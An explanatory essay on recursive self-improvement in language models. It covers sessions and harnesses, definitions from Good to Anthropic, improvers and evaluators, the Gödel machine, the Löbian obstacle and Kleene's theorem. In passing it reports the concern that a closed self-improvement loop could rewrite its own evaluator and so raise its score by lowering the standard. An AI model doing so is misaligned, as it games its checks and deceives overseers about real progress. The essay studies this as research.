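# Recursive self-improvement: what it requires, and what a language model can do within one session

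## How a language model works and what a restricted session allows

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a system could improve itself in a way that also makes it better at making the next improvement. The idea was theoretical for decades, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have put parts of it into practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes models that revise their own answers, train on text they wrote and rewrite the software around them. How much these methods can achieve depends on what a model can change while it runs, and most models can change less than one might expect.

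### Weights and tokens

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the result of this very long computation. The largest models have more than a trillion of them.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the training software runs the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, and scores its prediction of each token from the ones before. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training maximizes as

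L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that came next, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ is the weights. Suppose the text runs "the ship left the harbour", and the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.20. That token adds the natural logarithm of 0.20, about −1.61, to the sum. The software calculates which way to move each weight to raise the sum, then adjusts them all slightly. If "harbour" now gets 0.25, its contribution rises to −1.39. After trillions of such corrections, the weights support grammar, facts and a good deal of programming skill, although nobody entered any of it by hand.

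A model fresh from pretraining continues text well, but it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, according to the glossary of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Developers therefore train it further on smaller, more specific data (fine-tuning) and with rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly (reinforcement learning). Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the model's weights, but pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning one for a new task typically takes minutes to hours.

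To produce an answer, the finished model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. This doesn't happen during pretraining, because the software always supplies the true text, whatever the model predicted.

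Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that this requires training infrastructure, as well as new evaluations and safety checks for every update, and that new material could erase old abilities. So the weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

### The context and its end

The context is the text a model can read at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation, any files that the surrounding software has inserted, and the model's own output so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to a working memory. Its size is limited, to a million tokens in Claude Fable 5.2 and most other current Claude models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Accuracy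 and recall fall as the context fills.

The model itself stores nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a and has no record of what happened before. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding program Codex does this on every turn.

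A session is one continuous run of a model, from its first input until its context is gone. If a user points out on Monday that a price list has an error, the model can allow for the error for the rest of that session. A new session on Tuesday starts without the correction, because the correction did not change the model's weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Software can save the conversation and load it again, but this restores the old context and in effect continues the session.

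Some of the loss can happen before the session ends. When a conversation outgrows the context, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, and later summarizes the summary. In the experiments of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), this process lost 53 percentage points of knowledge within three rounds. Better summaries might lose less, but no summary can keep everything. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* advocates storing such knowledge in the weights.

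### Written reasoning and in-context learning

A model's output becomes part of its context, so the model can use its own writing as scratch paper. Suppose it is asked how many cookies each person gets if 16 people equally share four trays of two dozen. A model that answers immediately has to produce "6" without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes "4 × 24 = 96", it can use the 96 when it divides. Researchers call this chain of thought. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the 2022 experiment that made it popular, in which worked examples in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 16% to 47%. Developers have since trained models to work this way. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a reasoning model as one optimized to write out intermediate steps and to check itself more.

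The worked examples in the 2022 experiment changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In a simpler case, a prompt contains the lines "lamp → LAMP!" and "river → RIVER!", followed by "stone →". The model will very probably continue with "STONE!", although nobody stated the rule. Without the two example lines, it no longer does this. Researchers disagree about what kind of learning this is and how much it can achieve.

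### Agents and the harness

A model alone produces only text. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, and adds the results to the context. The model and harness together form an agent.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a context from its instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model first outputs a request to run the command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. The model can now write the edit. The loop continues, sometimes through hundreds of such calls, until the model outputs a message to the user with no further tool request.

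*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can do much better or worse under a different harness. A harness is ordinary text and code, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it far more easily than it could change a trillion weights.

### Four kinds of restricted session

In a restricted session, people limit what the model can reach. In a text-only session, the model can read and write text, but it has no tools and no external check of whether the text is right. A session with a checker adds an external system, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that reports whether the model's work is right. In a session with an editable harness, the model can also change its notes, instructions, tools or surrounding code, but not its weights. In a session with training access, the model can also change weights, either its own or those of another model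 it trains.

| Kind of session | What the model can read | What it can change | What feedback reaches it | What survives the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Instructions, the conversation, its own output | Only the text it adds to its context | None from outside; it can reread and judge its own text | The answer, if someone keeps it |
| With a checker | The same, plus the checker's reports | The text in its context, including the work it submits | Passes and failures, error messages, measurements | The answer, with the checker's verdict on it |
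| With an editable harness | The same, plus its notes, tools and other harness files | Its work and the harness, but not the weights | Results of work under the changed harness, if a checker is present; otherwise its own judgement | The answer, and any harness files that someone or some program saves |
| With training access | Usually all of the above, plus training data and training logs | Weights, its own or another model's, and often the harness too | Training scores and results on test tasks | The answer, saved files, and new weights if someone saves them |

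A deeper change does not necessarily last longer. A file of notes, for example, may outlast an update to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues observe that revised answers vanish when the episode ends and that weight updates made during use last for the session, while changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

### One task in all four

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a million numbers, and then to make it faster.

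In a text-only session, the model might begin with insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left past the larger ones. (A current model is unlikely to start there, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.) On a shuffled list of n numbers, this takes about n²/4 comparisons, or 250 billion for a million numbers. The model can do this calculation in writing, recognize that the count grows with the square of the list's length, and switch to merge sort, which sorts the two halves separately and then merges them. Merge sort needs roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 20 million for the same list. *Lessons Learned* (2025) estimates that a change of this type can make a program 1,000 times faster on large inputs.

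So the second program is very probably much better than the first, and the model wrote it without help. But it hasn't been run. If the merging step drops the last number of each list, the code may still look right, and the model that wrote it is the only check on whether the work is finished.

With a checker, the harness runs the program. A test shows that the list 2, 1, 3 came back as 1, 2, and the model fixes the fault. The harness then times the program at 0.30 seconds. After the model rearranges how the program uses memory, it takes 0.12 seconds, a speedup of 2.5. A checker for speed also has to test correctness, because a program that returned the list unchanged would run very fast without sorting it. *PerfCoder* (2025) calculated speedup by dividing the old running time by the new one, and ran every program on 20 test cases. It gave any program that failed a test a speedup of 1, meaning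 no gain.

Gains under such conditions can be substantial. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to optimize the loops in existing programs. After 30 iterations, the system reached an average speedup of 2.66x across 150 benchmark cases. On some programs, results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if each run starts from the same weights and an empty context, without benefiting from earlier runs.

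An editable harness lets the model save what it has learned. After the trouble with the merging step, it might write a note, "try empty lists, repeated values and lists already in order before timing anything", and a small script that generates such lists. When the user next asks for a program that sorts dates, the note is in the context and the script is among the tools. The model may then need fewer attempts to write that program, though the first program is no faster.

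Zhang and colleagues tested a systematic version of this. They gave each of three models a summary of its own failures and had it propose edits to its own harness. They kept an edit only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. On a benchmark of command-line work, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on the set whose records it never saw. Scores on that set helped decide which edits to keep, so the figure probably overstates the improvement a little.

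What the model gains this way is stored outside it, so another model can use it. In *Learning on the Job*, two models with fixed weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, each built up a store of written lessons and then used the other's. Mistral Large's success rate rose by about 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5's lessons, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by about 7 points with Mistral Large's.

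With training access, the model could instead collect its sorting programs and their measured times, pick the fast, correct ones as training data and start a fine-tuning run. The running model keeps its old weights until the software loads the new ones. If the training worked, a session with the new weights and an empty context would tend to produce the fast program on the first attempt, without reading a note.

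In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), a language model learned by reinforcement learning to sort numbers through comparisons and swaps. The researchers, not the model, designed the training. The model sorted four numbers perfectly after about 70 training steps but was not yet perfect on five. The paper compares this with the roughly one million steps needed by AlphaDev, a 2023 system. The comparison is loose because AlphaDev was looking for new and faster sorting algorithms, but it suggests that pretraining helps a lot with such a task.

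Updating a model's weights may also teach it less than one would hope. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reviews research that found a model can easily recite a fact newly trained into its weights but has more trouble combining it with other knowledge. A model trained on fast sorting programs might likewise reproduce them but fail to apply the technique to a different problem.

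The user may end up with the same fast program in every case. But in one case only the text in one context has also changed, in another a folder of notes and scripts has, and in the third the model's weights have. Which of these changes, if any, would count as the model improving itself?

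## What counts as recursive self-improvement

The saved notes and the new weights would both count under the widest definitions in use, but neither would count under the narrowest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use the term inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost every technology in history. Others mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which describes none so far. Much of the disagreement goes back to an argument older than the term.

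### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better ones than people can. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" and that people would fall far behind.

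Good left several steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied most of them, and with the help of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, one can write the argument out in full:

1. People will design a machine that far surpasses them in all intellectual work.
2. Designing intelligent machines is intellectual work, so the machine is better at it than people are.
3. A better designer can design a more intelligent machine than a worse designer can.
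4. The machine can therefore design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.
5. Its successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to every later machine.
6. Each machine does what it is capable of.
7. So a series of ever more intelligent machines will follow.

People have disputed several of these premises. The premise that people will design such a machine is a prediction, which Chalmers defends separately, partly by arguing that people will one day be able to emulate a human brain. The claim about better designers assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, as Chalmers acknowledges. It could also fail if a better designer only produces the same machine sooner or with fewer resources. Finally, a machine may not do what it is capable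 of, and Chalmers mentions disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention as possible obstacles.

Even if all of Good's premises are true, they imply only that each machine will be more intelligent than the last, which need not lead to an explosion. The premises would hold if the first machine scored 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors scored 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. No machine would then ever reach 120. The premises would also hold if each machine beat its predecessor by 10%, in which case the fiftieth successor would score about 11,700.

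The second series requires a further premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even that doesn't determine how long each generation takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for decades that an explosion is a serious possibility, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the size of the returns as an open problem and calls the case in which they run out an "intelligence fizzle". Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the growth assumptions behind the explosion as scientifically implausible. Showing that machines can design better machines is therefore not enough to establish an explosion, which also requires evidence about rates that Good did not have.

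### From seed AI to automated laboratories

The term "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its origin is unclear, but Yudkowsky popularized it, and may have coined it, in writings from 2001 and 2008. He called the starting point a seed AI. *Seed AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, defines this as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might begin with very little intelligence, whereas Good's machine starts far beyond human ability and designs other machines rather than rewriting itself.

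In an essay of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky considered what happens when a process that is good at developing other processes begins to work on itself. He expected it either to flatline or to "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. He reasoned that people have improved their tools, knowledge and scientific methods, but the brain that does the improving has hardly changed in ten thousand years, whereas an AI could change the part of itself that does the thinking.

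The economist Robin Hanson, debating with Yudkowsky that week, objected that growth often feeds on itself. For example, better transport allows a larger and more specialized economy, which then builds better transport. Yudkowsky answered that a process is recursive when the final output of a chain of improvements changes the design of the improver near the start. Hanson replied that his examples had loops of that kind too. He was at least partly right, so defining recursive self-improvement by feedback alone is too broad, because it would include much of economic history.

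LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to improve its own ability to make self-improvements. The entry adds that each step will then yield exponentially more improvement than the last, but this doesn't follow. In the series that never reaches 120, the gains shrink even though every machine is a better designer than the one before.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes a program without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but still do the same thing. Self-improvement, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, makes a program perform better, as when it tunes its own settings. It is unlikely to replace the program's underlying method with a fundamentally more capable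 one. Recursive or strong self-improvement requires that a system "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster type of memory would qualify, but just buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at this level.

By 2026 AI companies had begun to use the term for something they might build soon, and its meaning had shifted towards autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) applies it to an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". A system could meet this definition but not Yampolskiy's if it built its successor without help and the successor was no better at building the next one. A laboratory could meet Yampolskiy's but not Anthropic's if its ability to improve itself grew every year while people still chose the research. *The Dynamics of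 Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a deliberately broad definition, which covers systems that edit their own files or build entirely new ones, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

Cunningham and colleagues set the term aside and use four others:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input to the system tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have some.
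- R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ the researchers.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.
- An intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is a mathematical idealization, and stronger than anything Good needed.

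Full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The four terms prevent the common mistake of assuming that it does, but they are mostly about whole industries over years. To judge what one model has done in one session, it helps to ask three smaller questions, all drawn from the older definitions.

### What is the "self"?

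For a language model, the "self" in self-improvement could be the weights, the model together with its harness, a line of successive models, or a company with its staff and computers. Whether a change counts as self-improvement can depend on which of these is meant. When the model in the sorting example saved a note about testing empty lists, the model together with its harness improved, but the weights stayed the same.

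Yampolskiy argues that source code can't serve as the self either, because a recursively improving system might replace nearly all of its code several times. He suggests avoiding the problem by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio doubts that the problem is so easy to avoid and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. An improvement loop needs something that generates a signal of what is better, and something that can change that signal. In practice, developers install an automatic signal for a particular task, such as a test that code must pass. On this view, a model that seems to improve itself is improving with the help of a specific substitute for human judgement. Salvaggio compares a fully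 closed loop, which produces noise without new input, to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Running many agents at once doesn't add much variety, because they all come from the same training.

Salvaggio supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The study is evidence about those agents, and later ones may do better, so it doesn't show that a closed loop must fail.

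One reply is that the feedback process matters more than whether the machine stays the same. In Good's argument, each machine designs a different machine, and the reasoning works just as well as it would for a machine that modified itself. If model A builds a better model B, and B builds a still better C, it makes little practical difference whether A, B and C count as the same system.

This seems right about identity, but it doesn't explain where the signal comes from. If employees have to notice that a benchmark has become useless and write a new one, the loop includes them and may go no faster than they do. The safest policy is probably to count everything the loop cannot run without as part of the self, and then ask which parts improved and which parts caused the improvement.

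### Improved by which evaluator?

Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has to mean better by some measure. For a program with a single task, it is fairly easy to choose a measure, such as errors, time or memory. A general-purpose system is harder to judge because, as Yampolskiy points out, it may get better in one area and worse in another. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's score on programming from 60 to 70 and lowers its score on translation from 80 to 72. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether the user needs the model for programming or translation.

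Recursive self-improvement depends most on skill at improving AI systems, which may be quite a narrow skill. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at the wider range of work in the economy. A self-improvement loop could then accelerate as measured by those benchmarks while people outside the laboratory noticed little.

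### Has the improver become better?

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the thing that changes from the mechanism that changes it, which they call the improver. The improver proposes changes, evaluates them, selects some and applies them. One step of improvement is then

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where Xₖ is the current version of the thing under improvement, Φₖ is the feedback and Iₖ is the improver. Xₖ might be an essay, a set of weights or a harness. If the same improver I does every step, X can get better for a long time without any recursion. The process becomes recursive when a step also changes the improver, and Iₖ₊₁ is better at its job than Iₖ.

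A rising score isn't enough to show that a system is getting better at improving agents. Liu and colleagues stress that a system may keep producing better agents with a fixed strategy. Shrinking gains don't rule out recursion either. Suppose an improver raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 50%, and a revised improver then raises it from 50% to 54%. The revised improver may be worse, or the remaining tasks may be harder. A fair test would give both improvers identical copies of the 40% agent and the same amount of computing time. If the original reaches 50% and the revised one reaches 55%, the revised improver is better, even though its gain in actual use was smaller.

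This sort of comparison is demanding, but without it one is likely to mistake a better product for a better improver.

### Six hard cases

A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers also optimize what they translate, and such a compiler can be applied to its own source code. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that the gains would stop after a few more passes. A job that originally took the compiler 100 seconds would take 80, then about 77.6, and little less after that. The self is clearly the compiler, and the evaluator is clearly speed with unchanged results. But this is self-improvement without being recursive self-improvement, because the compiler only applies its existing optimization rules faster and doesn't discover new ones.

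Engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips go into better computers, which help design the next chips. The improver gets better because faster computers can simulate and check more designs. This counts as recursive improvement of an industry, including its engineers, software and factories, rather than of any single chip. The loop does not sustain its own growth or acceleration, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on semiconductors in which a 1% advance in the technology raised the pace of further advances by much less than 1%, so steady progress took more and more research effort.

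The third case is a program that learns a board game through self-play, acting as its own opponent. The rules determine who won, and the training software adjusts the program's weights to make winning moves more likely. As the program gets stronger, so does its opponent, and the games become more instructive. This is self-improvement, often dramatic, and one could call it slightly recursive. But it isn't recursive in Yampolskiy's strong sense, because the software that turns games into weight changes stays the same, and playing better doesn't make the program better at inventing training methods. Yudkowsky calls an arrangement like this, in which one component optimizes another, "non-recursive optimization", a term Yampolskiy repeats.

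A chatbot that revises an essay produces, at best, a better essay. Chen and colleagues would call this self-improvement, because their definition includes a system's outputs. Liu and colleagues make a stricter distinction, which is more useful here. Even if the user keeps the revised text, they don't count the agent as lastingly improved unless something reusable has also changed, such as its weights or harness. If the chatbot also writes down a lesson, such as "state the conclusion earlier", its later essays in the same session may be better too, but the chatbot wouldn't be any better at finding lessons.

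When a model rewrites its own instructions, the agent changes, and tests can establish whether it changed for the better. The edit is a candidate for recursion only if it could make the agent better at editing its instructions. "Before you edit these instructions, find the most frequent cause of failure" could do that, whereas "Always check the date format" only makes the agent better at its tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured higher pass rates after models edited their own harnesses, which shows that the agents got better at command-line tasks, but not that they got better at editing harnesses. Unless someone tests that as well, the result should be called self-improvement of the agent, with recursion possible but unproven.

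The last case is a laboratory whose models write most of its code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code at Anthropic, while people still chose the goals. Writing this code doesn't change Claude itself but benefits later models, so the self must be at least a line of successors. The loop also needs the staff, who decide what to try and which results to trust. Yampolskiy called improvement by such mixed teams indirect recursive improvement, and was reluctant to call it self-improvement while the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. The process is recursive if the self is the company, which has very probably become a better improver, but not if the self is Claude. It also doesn't meet Anthropic's own definition, since no model there designs and develops its successor without people.

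### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues divide the field differently, into bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. They describe it as measurable and convergent, meaning that it settles down. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard, so in principle it need not settle. A model that speeds up its sorting program against a timer and a set of tests is doing bounded self-refinement. It would move towards the open-ended kind if it also rewrote the tests or changed its goal.

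They also ask who checks the improvement. A person may review each change, or an automatic signal may check the changes while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers they survey are about bounded self-refinement, mostly with an automatic signal and human auditors. They think the risks are greatest where a closed loop also rewrites its own evaluator, since such a system could raise its score by lowering the standard.

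The division helps in spotting that danger, but it doesn't cover every case, because "criteria or machinery" combines two changes that can happen separately. For example, a system might search for mathematical proofs and rewrite its own search method, while a proof checker it cannot alter judges the results. Read literally, the definition classes this system as bounded because its evaluator is fixed and external, but the system is recursive by Yampolskiy's definition because its improver gets better. It is clearer to reserve "bounded self-refinement" for procedures that do not themselves improve, and to treat the proof-searching system as recursive self-improvement under a fixed standard.

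Improvement can continue indefinitely even if the evaluator is fixed. A checklist for essays has a maximum score, but a proof checker sets no such limit because there is always another theorem to prove. Whether a process converges depends on the supply of problems, how quickly returns diminish, and whether the evaluator changes.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Their scheme takes the objective as given, so it can't be used to judge whether that objective is still the right one. It also classifies changes one at a time, so it can't represent the history of a system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, and then its way of doing research. That history would be the most direct evidence of recursion, and they know of no measurement in their survey that captures it.

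The formal theory is most developed for the case where the standard is fixed and the improver can change. Its best-known design is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change would serve its goal.

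## Whether a system must understand itself to improve itself

The Gödel machine is the extreme case of improvement through self-knowledge, because its proofs rely on a full description of its own hardware and software. Schmidhuber designed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) so that people would no longer have to invent better problem-solving methods and prove that they work. Nobody can run one usefully, and the reasons help show how much self-knowledge a more practical system would need.

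### The Gödel machine

The machine's software has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and may be quite poor at first. The other is a proof searcher. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs of computing, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the goal. In Schmidhuber's main example, the goal is to maximize

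u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The machine carries out the rewrite only after it has proved that

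u(switch now) > u(do not switch now)

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that switching now has a higher expected reward than continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite has an expected reward of 100, and the present software would earn 90 if it never changed. If further search would lead to another rewrite with a net expected reward of 120, the machine cannot soundly prove that it should accept the first one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and initial search method, as long as the axioms are consistent.

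Schmidhuber prefers proof to testing because the machine's goal covers its whole lifetime, and testing a behaviour until its full value is known could take that long. The machine may replace its goal only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. This rule still allows the machine to discard its self-knowledge. In an environment that rewards one simple action repeated forever, it might delete its proof searcher to save time.

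The search for proofs is a large obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions would get about one part in 10⁵⁰ of the time. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that it should.

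Someone would also have to write the axioms, which might be manageable for a robot that earns rewards by pressing a lever. For a language model, the axioms would have to formally describe what users want and how changing the weights affects whether they get it. Nobody has such a description. Finally, the machine can't adopt an improvement, however good, unless it can prove the improvement's value. Later systems that rewrite their own code mostly use tests instead of proofs.

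### Löb's obstacle

Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing time. In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals and standards, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building agent B, which is faster but has the same axioms and the same rule. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves safe really is safe. For every possible action, A must therefore prove from T:

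If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of this kind proves "if T proves P, then P", it also proves P. So if A could prove the guarantee for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, even harmful ones. Trustworthy axioms can't prove that, so they can't prove the guarantee either, and A cannot approve B. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

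A could avoid this problem by having stronger axioms than B, including one that T is reliable. But then B would need a successor with weaker axioms than its own, and so on, so a series of agents meant to improve would lose logical strength at every step.

The obstacle matters for the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because it must already account for how the first rewrite affects them. Such a proof would cover them, but Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that the machine could find one for a rewrite whose value depends on the soundness of the machine's own future proofs.

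Agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty may avoid the obstacle, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties, but the paper sketches first results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Even a small risk in each generation adds up over a long series. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of preserving the original goals, the chance that 100 generations all do so is about 37%.

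### Programs that contain their own description

One might think that no system could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. This short Python program shows how to avoid the regress:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The program prints exactly its own code. The text between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole line, and `%r` marks a gap in it. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The template doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, because the program uses it both as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills it.

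In the late 1940s John von Neumann had a similar idea for a machine that builds copies of itself. One part copies a blueprint without interpreting it, another follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and a controller gives the new machine the copy of the blueprint. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build others as complex as themselves or more so.

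Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, is more general. Take any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program. According to the theorem, there is always a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

φₑ = φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the behaviour of program e. If f turns each program x into a program that prints x, then e is a program that prints its own code. More usefully, a programmer can write "take my own source code" as a step in any program, because an ordinary program that does the same thing always exists. The theorem does not imply that an existing program, such as a language model, has access to its own code.

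### The introspection conjecture

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, used Kleene's theorem to design a program that improves itself in four steps:

1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It simulates that code for at most T steps and records what happens.
3. An evaluator V judges the record.
4. A modifier M uses the judgement to write a new version of the code, which runs next.

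For example, a program might simulate its first million steps, find that it spent 600,000 of them recalculating the same table, and write a version that stores the table. The simulation needs a step limit because it might otherwise never finish, and Kleene's theorem requires a procedure that always finishes. The limit also prevents the program from detecting a fault that first appears at step 1,000,001.

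Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call this ability introspection. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the first self-improving version has this architecture. Otherwise, they expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall. The architecture would make sustained improvement possible but wouldn't guarantee it, because the evaluator or the modifier may be bad.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program that can rewrite itself exists. Another theorem shows that such a program can become any other program through a finite series of rewrites, so no part of its code is permanently safe from change. If a safety rule has to survive every rewrite, something outside the program must enforce it. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order. It therefore shows that the system can reach a better program,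 but not that it would recognize that program or reach it in a reasonable time.

Another theorem comes closer to the conjecture. Suppose a system can compute and make any chosen edit to any part of itself, leave the rest unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards. Suppose also that nobody gives it its own code. The system must then contain a description of itself and a mechanism that reads it. The proof considers the edit that changes nothing, which requires the system to output its entire code.

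However, the theorem is about the ability to make every possible edit, and a system may improve for a long time while able to make only some of them. The step from that ability to sustained improvement is conjectural. The paper acknowledges that its comparison with von Neumann's threshold is an analogy, and it offers no measure of complexity that would locate a threshold for language models.

They also show that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine when the evaluator is a proof checker and the modifier is a proof searcher. It then has the Gödel machine's guarantee of optimality, but it also needs the same axioms and proofs.

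### Improvement without a self-model

The most obvious counterexample is evolution, which improved brains over hundreds of millions of years without any animal simulating its own brain to choose the next mutation. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang exclude blind mutation from their theorem and associate it with von Neumann's degenerative machines. But they also explain how random changes to a self-copying machine's blueprint, followed by selection, can produce more capable descendants. This seems closer to what happened on Earth.

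Evolution shows that a system can improve without a model of itself, though the process may be very inefficient. A genome is a stored description that cells both copy and read, as von Neumann's design requires, but it doesn't simulate the organism or identify its faults. Improvement came instead through natural selection, which required an enormous amount of time and an enormous number of failed variants.

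An engineer can improve a language model without knowing what any particular weight does, by changing the data or the training code, training the model and testing the result. The engineer could also be a model that trains its own successor. A line of such models could improve recursively without any of them inspecting its own weights.

Each model would need a description of the training process, including the code, the data, the settings and the results of earlier runs. This is far easier to handle than a description of the weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, while a context of a million tokens holds about four megabytes of English text. The training code may fit in that context, and the model can sample the data or search it with tools.

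The training process is also a description of the weights in roughly von Neumann's sense, since running it produces them. If that counts as a self-description, the conjecture may still hold, but in a much weaker form. It would require little more than access to whatever the system deliberately changes, which is close to obvious.

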